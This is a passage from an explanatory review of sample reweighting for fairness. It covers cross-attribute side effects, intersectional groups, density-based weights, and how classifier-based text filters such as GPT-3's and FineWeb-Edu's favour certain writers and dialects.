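The Florida patients probably resembled this second case, since high pain was more common both among non-White patients and in deprived areas. Count-based weights for deprivation should then have narrowed the racial gap. The racial bias appeared to grow instead, and equal-cell weights could explain why. They lower the weighted share of high-pain patients from 61 to 50 per cent, so the model flags fewer people of every race. Before weighting, it flagged 68 per cent of White patients and about 83 per cent of non-White patients. If both rates fell by 15 points, the gap would stay the same, but the ratio of the non-White rate to the White rate would rise from 1.22 to 1.28 and break the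 rule.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured such side effects more broadly in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. They applied 11 corrections to one attribute at a time and checked a second attribute, using five datasets, four kinds of model and three measures of fairness. Count-based reweighting made the second attribute less fair in 49 per cent of these tests, with large harm in only 2.5 per cent. Across all 11 methods, the average was 57.5 per cent for any harm and 29.1 per cent for large harm, so reweighting was one of the less harmful corrections. According to *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), several newer methods also keep the harm to the second attribute to 5 per cent or less.

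Chen and colleagues also found that harm was less common when the two attributes were more positively correlated, meaning that people disadvantaged on one tended to be disadvantaged on the other. This agrees with the example above, but the evidence is weak because all the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.10, and two healthcare datasets with almost the same correlation gave quite different results.

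### When the gap has another cause

The attribute that shows a gap is sometimes the wrong one to weight. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, partly with chest X-rays. They selected training images in which patients with a particular lung condition usually had a pacemaker and patients without it usually did not. This pattern held for 95 per cent of the images of one sex and 80 per cent of the other. The model learned to use pacemakers to predict the condition, which made it more accurate for one sex than for the other.

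Weighting by sex cannot fix this, because the condition was equally common in both sexes, which makes every count-based weight 1. Alloula and colleagues built three more datasets with the same structure, from digits, faces and online comments, and tried two weighting methods. Without correction, accuracy for the worse-off group averaged 70.5 per cent. Weighting by the outcome and the attribute that showed the gap gave 69.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Weighting by the outcome and the misleading feature raised accuracy to 77.9 per cent, and using all three raised it to 79.2 per cent.

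The last step helps because weighting by pacemaker and condition alone disturbs the balance between the sexes. It gives more weight to the rare images in which pacemaker and condition don't match, and fewer of those images show the sex with the 95 per cent match. That sex's share of the total weight therefore falls from 50 to 37 per cent.

### Combining attributes

Weighting each attribute separately can also miss bias against particular combinations of attributes. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women. If 80 per cent of White women and Black men have a favourable outcome but only 40 per cent of White men and Black women do, the rate is 60 per cent for each race and each gender. The weights based on race alone or gender alone are then all 1, so the differences between the four groups remain.

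Chen and colleagues point out that when attributes are corrected one after another, the weights for the second can undermine those for the first. In *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, Wang and Yang (2025) found a similar effect with a different correction method in predictions of sepsis deaths and unfinished addiction treatment. Correcting race and sex in sequence favoured whichever was corrected first, while correcting them together gave more balanced results.

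Count-based weights can handle two attributes together by treating each combination as a group. When Chen and colleagues did this, the largest gap between any two combinations shrank in 90 per cent of tests, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 per cent. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined who gains and loses from seven corrections for two attributes. The corrections generally reduced positive predictions for the most privileged combination and increased them for the two least privileged.

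Each of Chen and colleagues' datasets had at least 7,000 people divided into only eight cells, one for each combination of two attributes and an outcome. Each further attribute multiplies the number of cells, as in the Florida data.

| Attributes combined | Cells | Patients per cell | Non-English speakers per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 3,566 | 115 |
| + sex | 8 | 1,783 | 57 |
| + race | 16 | 891 | 29 |
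| + health literacy | 32 | 446 | 14 |
| + age | 96 | 149 | 5 |
| + deprivation | 288 | 50 | 1.6 |
| + insurance | 864 | 17 | 0.5 |

With all seven attributes, 432 of the cells are for non-English speakers. There are only 229 such patients, so at least 203 of those cells must be empty, and reweighting can't fill them.

Cells with only a few people produce erratic weights. In a group of ten, one would expect about six people with high pain and four with low pain. If the split is nine to one by chance, the formula gives the single low-pain patient a weight of 3.9, even though the imbalance does not reflect bias. Davoudi and colleagues did not try reweighting by pairs of attributes because it would have created too many small groups.

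*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) concludes that turning every combination into a new attribute is inadequate for this reason. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proposes correcting every group defined by a single attribute, but only those combinations with enough people. It argues that equal results in a tiny sample are weak evidence about the wider population. The drawback is that people in the smallest combinations get only the broader corrections.

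Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested how much combinations of attributes matter in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*. One of their methods, which Saini and colleagues describe as evolving sample weights, is designed to lower the highest false negative rate in any group while keeping the model accurate overall, so making predictions worse for a better-served group does not help meet either goal.

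On 160,016 visits to a Boston emergency department, the average false negative rate across combinations of race and gender was 14.2 per cent without correction. Correcting for race and gender separately lowered it to 13.2 per cent, and correcting for them in combination lowered it to 12.5 per cent, with almost no change in overall performance. For American Indian and Alaska Native men, who accounted for about 0.1 per cent of visits, using combinations lowered the rate from 21.8 to 20.6 per cent, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. The analysis excluded smaller groups.

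### Estimating densities instead of counting cells

When an attribute such as age or an outcome such as a crime rate has a different value in almost every record, most cells contain one record or none. Xi and Yu's (2025) *FairReweighing* keeps the count-based formula but replaces its counts with estimates of how densely records cluster around each value, so a 41-year-old contributes to the estimate for people aged 40. One version counts the records within a fixed distance of the value. The other places a small bell curve on each record and adds the curves together.

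Xi and Yu tested the method on data from 1,994 US communities, using a model that predicted the crime rate. The attributes were the percentages of Black, White and Asian residents, and the weights covered all three at once. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in crime rates that the model explains. The last three columns measure how much the model's predictions reveal about each percentage once the true crime rate is known. A value of 0 means they reveal nothing.

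| Weights | R² | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 0.201 | 0.274 | 0.002 |
| Fixed distance | 0.529 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| Bell curves | 0.493 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Both versions removed most of the bias linked to the Black and White percentages without adding any for the Asian percentage. However, the resulting models explained noticeably less of the variation in crime.

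Xi and Yu prove that their weights make a model fair in this sense on its training data if people with the same outcome have similar other characteristics regardless of group. Linked attributes break that condition. For example, the proof no longer applies if non-White patients with high pain live in more deprived areas than White patients with high pain.

Density estimates also help little with categories such as language, which have no nearby values whose data could inform the estimate. In tests where attributes and outcomes had two values each, density-ratio reweighting gave exactly the same results as count-based reweighting, so it would not change the Florida language weights.

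Even for percentages and ages, each added attribute leaves fewer nearby records. If the 1,994 communities were spread evenly, a window covering a tenth of one variable's range would contain about 200 of them. A window that narrow on all three percentages and the crime rate would contain 0.2 on average.

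## Choosing text for language models: a reference set that favours some writers

OpenAI designed the text filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to select better-written training text, not to correct a race or gender skew. The filter used the same mathematics as classifier-based reweighting, and researchers later found that it favoured articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban parts of the United States.

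### The GPT-3 filter as a density ratio

GPT-3 learned mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose quality varies widely. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to represent good writing. OpenAI trained a logistic regression classifier to tell this curated text from raw Common Crawl by the words in each document. The classifier then scored every Common Crawl document by its estimated probability of coming from the curated text.

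This is the classifier method again, with the curated text as the reference set. If the two sets are the same size, a score of s corresponds to a density ratio of s / (1 − s). OpenAI did not use the ratio directly. For each document it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small values, and kept the document if the number was greater than one minus the score. The rule works out as

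chance of keeping a document = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

| Score | Density ratio | Chance of being kept | Chance relative to a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 42% | 16 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 91% | 35 |

The chance of keeping a document rises with its density ratio, but not in proportion to it. OpenAI called this "re-weighting" and chose the exponent of 9 to match the scores the classifier gave to WebText. A rule that reproduced the reference set's scores exactly would keep documents in proportion to their density ratios, but a rule with one adjustable number can only approximate this. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset built with the same rule, used an exponent of 3 because that left the amount of text its developers needed.

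Filtering and the removal of duplicates cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3 per cent of its original size. A document with a score of zero had a 1 in 512 chance of being kept. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model trained with a similar filter, explains that including some low-scoring pages guards against systematic biases in the classifier. Including them preserves overlap in principle, but keeping one in 512 of the zero-scoring documents leaves very little to learn from.

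### Importance resampling

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, point out that the GPT-3 rule does not guarantee that the selected text resembles the target. Their method, DSIR, estimates the density ratio and draws passages with probabilities proportional to it. Unlike weighting the loss, this avoids training on passages that aren't drawn.

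Estimating a ratio for whole passages would be very hard, so DSIR reduces each passage to counts of its words and pairs of neighbouring words, sorted into 10,000 buckets. For each word or pair, it divides the bucket's frequency in the reference set by its frequency in the raw text. It then multiplies these ratios together to get the passage's weight, so small differences in style compound. If "I" makes up 1 per cent of the reference set but 2 per cent of the raw text, each "I" halves a passage's weight, and five of them divide it by 32.

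Xie and colleagues selected text from *The Pile* with Wikipedia and books as the target, then trained small language models on it. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, the models averaged 82.3 with DSIR, 80.3 with random selection and 79.9 with the GPT-3 rule. The GPT-3 rule may have done badly because the developers of *The Pile* had already filtered its web pages that way.

The choice of target also affected performance. In a test with eight specialised tasks, training on text selected for the worst-matching target lowered performance by 6 per cent on average. Xie and colleagues warn that DSIR could amplify biases in the target examples, and suggest that a different target could instead bring in more text about underrepresented groups, but they tested neither possibility.

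### School newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it rated highly. They trained their version on 240 million words of curated text and 240 million from Common Crawl, and it correctly identified the source of 92 per cent of new text. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The articles share a genre and their writers are of similar age, which removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between websites.

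For 968 of the schools, they related each school's average score to data on the school and its neighbourhood. The table shows how much the score, on a scale from 0 to 100, differed with each characteristic when the others stayed the same.

| Characteristic | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| Ten points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
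| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. If one public school is in a county that is 80 points more rural than another's, with 40 points fewer graduates, a quarter of the home values and an eighth of the students, its predicted score is about 12 points lower. Under OpenAI's rule, an article with a score of 0.30 has a 0.84 per cent chance of being kept, nearly twice the 0.46 per cent chance for an article with a score of 0.18.

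Together, the characteristics explained only 14 per cent of the variation in scores between schools. The study is weaker evidence about race than about wealth and place. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school, only the share of Asian students had a clear association with the score, which was positive, while the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no clear association. This does not rule out a racial bias, because school averages cannot show how the filter treats individual writers.

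The filter's scores tracked other measures of quality poorly, which weakens the argument that it favoured richer schools because they produce better articles. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. In 12,100 English-proficiency essays, the correlation between examiners' marks and the filter's scores was only 0.12. The essay question had a very large effect, with essays about advertising scoring 67 points higher than those on the comparison question. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, the filter favoured non-fiction over poetry and plays. It had learned to recognise text that resembled its reference set, and a density ratio measures only that resemblance.

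### Same classifier, different reference sets

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only the reference set changes. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Four of the filters used the same kind of classifier and the same raw web text but different reference sets.

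The table shows, by occupation, whose pages most often scored in the top and bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, every figure would be about 10 per cent.

| Reference set | Often in the top tenth | Often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, estate agents 23% |
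| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, estate agents 25% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, crafters 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, "mommas" 20% |

These filters favour game developers over quilters, though nobody building them intended this. The preferences came from the reference sets, mostly from their topics. Lucy and colleagues did not measure race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages, but a filter that disfavours pages by self-described "mommas" clearly affects some women's writing.

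Only some of the expected biases appeared. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but pages by individuals generally scored higher than those by organisations, and a country's scores had no significant relation to its economic output. One of the filters meant to keep only English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as those associated with Northern Europe, partly because some of the East Asian pages mixed English with another language.

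### Gender and race

Knowing who wrote the reference set is not enough to predict which way a filter will skew the data. Although 71 per cent of Reddit's users were male in 2016, the WebText-style filter rebuilt in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) removed a larger share of web-page mentions of Western men (44.6 per cent) than of Western women (33.1 per cent). Across all the people identified in the pages, women's share of mentions rose from 21.5 to 24.7 per cent. The study did not measure the gender of the pages' writers, so these results apply only to the people mentioned.

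Filters for harmful content had the opposite effect, as OpenAI's image filters had. A word list aimed at sexual content removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. The same word list had flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two human annotators would have kept most of the flagged text they reviewed.

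Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on race in *Data Caricatures*. They searched 12 training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. They also ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web texts in this variety and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, although Wikipedia is mostly in White Mainstream English.

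### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Developers now rely less on Wikipedia and books as the reference set. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset, a language model rated the educational value of sample pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned to imitate the ratings. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Developers still used the dataset in 2026, for example to train the model described in *EngGPT2* (2026).

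The target is now a written instruction instead of a collection of text. The FineWeb-Edu instruction, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies to other languages, gives documents points for clear writing and relevance to school curricula. But the scores still favour one style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting 100,000 documents in the style of Wikipedia raised their average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49.

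A fixed threshold is also stricter than OpenAI's random rule, because a page just below the threshold has no chance of selection. Deas and colleagues labelled about 300 documents per million as African American Language in FineWeb, but only 9 per million in FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from FineWeb. These counts are rough because the labels came from a tool built for Twitter posts, and native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the labelled texts they checked in another dataset.

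Some developers choose reference examples by how well the resulting models perform on benchmarks. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several reference sets, chose one that combined instructions and their answers with posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept the top 10 per cent of documents. *MiniCPM4* (2025) uses only examples that improve a model trained on them. This makes the benchmarks part of the target, so developers don't notice losses that the benchmarks don't measure. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which restricting image captions to English raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but harmed performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

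*ICLHerd* (2026) criticises classifier-based filters for scoring each document separately and ignoring the make-up of the selected set. Like DSIR, its own method aims to select a set whose distribution is close to that of a small target sample. Outsiders can rarely check how commercial developers filter their data. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that the recent ones mostly describe their filters in general terms without releasing them.

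### What else the weights change

A developer who wants only a better gender balance can run into the same problem as OpenAI. Suppose 70 per cent of the writers in a web dataset are men, and 40 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have degrees. The developer finds a reference set of newspaper articles written by equal numbers of men and women, but 80 per cent of these writers have degrees.

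| Writers | Web dataset | Reference set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with degrees | 28% | 40% | 1.43 |
| Men without degrees | 42% | 10% | 0.24 |
| Women with degrees | 12% | 40% | 3.33 |
| Women without degrees | 18% | 10% | 0.56 |

Perfectly estimated weights raise women's share from 30 to 50 per cent, as intended. They also cut the share of women without degrees from 18 to 10 per cent, which a check of the gender balance alone would not reveal. The same happens with topic, region, dialect and anything else the classifier can detect.

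Weights based on gender alone would avoid this and raise the share of women without degrees to 30 per cent, but they require knowing each writer's gender. Gururangan and colleagues warn that recording writers' demographic details on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance. A compromise is to limit the features used to estimate the ratio, as OpenAI did with its weak classifier for DALL-E 2. DSIR's word counts are a poor choice because vocabulary varies so much with topic and dialect.

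Giving more weight to a group's language can also amplify text that the group did not write. In C4, another web dataset, native speakers judged that 51 per cent of the texts with features of African American Language were probably not by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and the rest included company posts that imitated the variety to sell products. Tripling the weight of everything labelled as African American Language would triple the weight of these texts too.

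### Choosing the target population

A developer who does want demographic balance has to decide what balance means. The table compares three possible targets for an invented dataset in which 97 per cent of the text comes from group A, 2.5 per cent from group B and 0.5 per cent from group C. The population and user shares are also invented.

| Target | Shares of A, B and C | Weights | Effective sample size |
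|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.34, 13, 67 | 4% of the dataset |
| Census shares | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.82, 6, 10 | 49% |
| Users served | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.52, 16, 20 | 12% |

Giving each group an equal share suits a model that should work equally well for everyone, because a small group's way of writing takes as many examples to learn as a large group's. However, equal shares reduce precision and depend on how the developer defines the groups. For example, splitting B into two groups would raise its members' combined share from a third to a half.

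Census shares provide a public standard that the developer did not invent. Deas and colleagues judged the 12 datasets against US demographics. However, a national census is a poor guide for a model with users all over the world. If the text matched census shares, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would also still supply only 1 per cent of the text.

The mathematics most directly supports choosing a reference set that matches users' text, because training then minimises the average loss over the text the model will process. Xie and colleagues take this view of specialised models, whose target should represent the tasks people will use them for. A medical assistant for a district where many patients speak African American Language would need far more text in that language than a national average suggests. But people tend to abandon a product that works badly for them, so a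 target based on current users can preserve the performance gap that drove others away.

Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose, and ask developers to document how and why they chose their text. Benchmarks also need to match the target. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of how web datasets cover cultural topics in different regions, found some text for every combination of topic and region it checked, but no benchmark for 21 per cent of those combinations.
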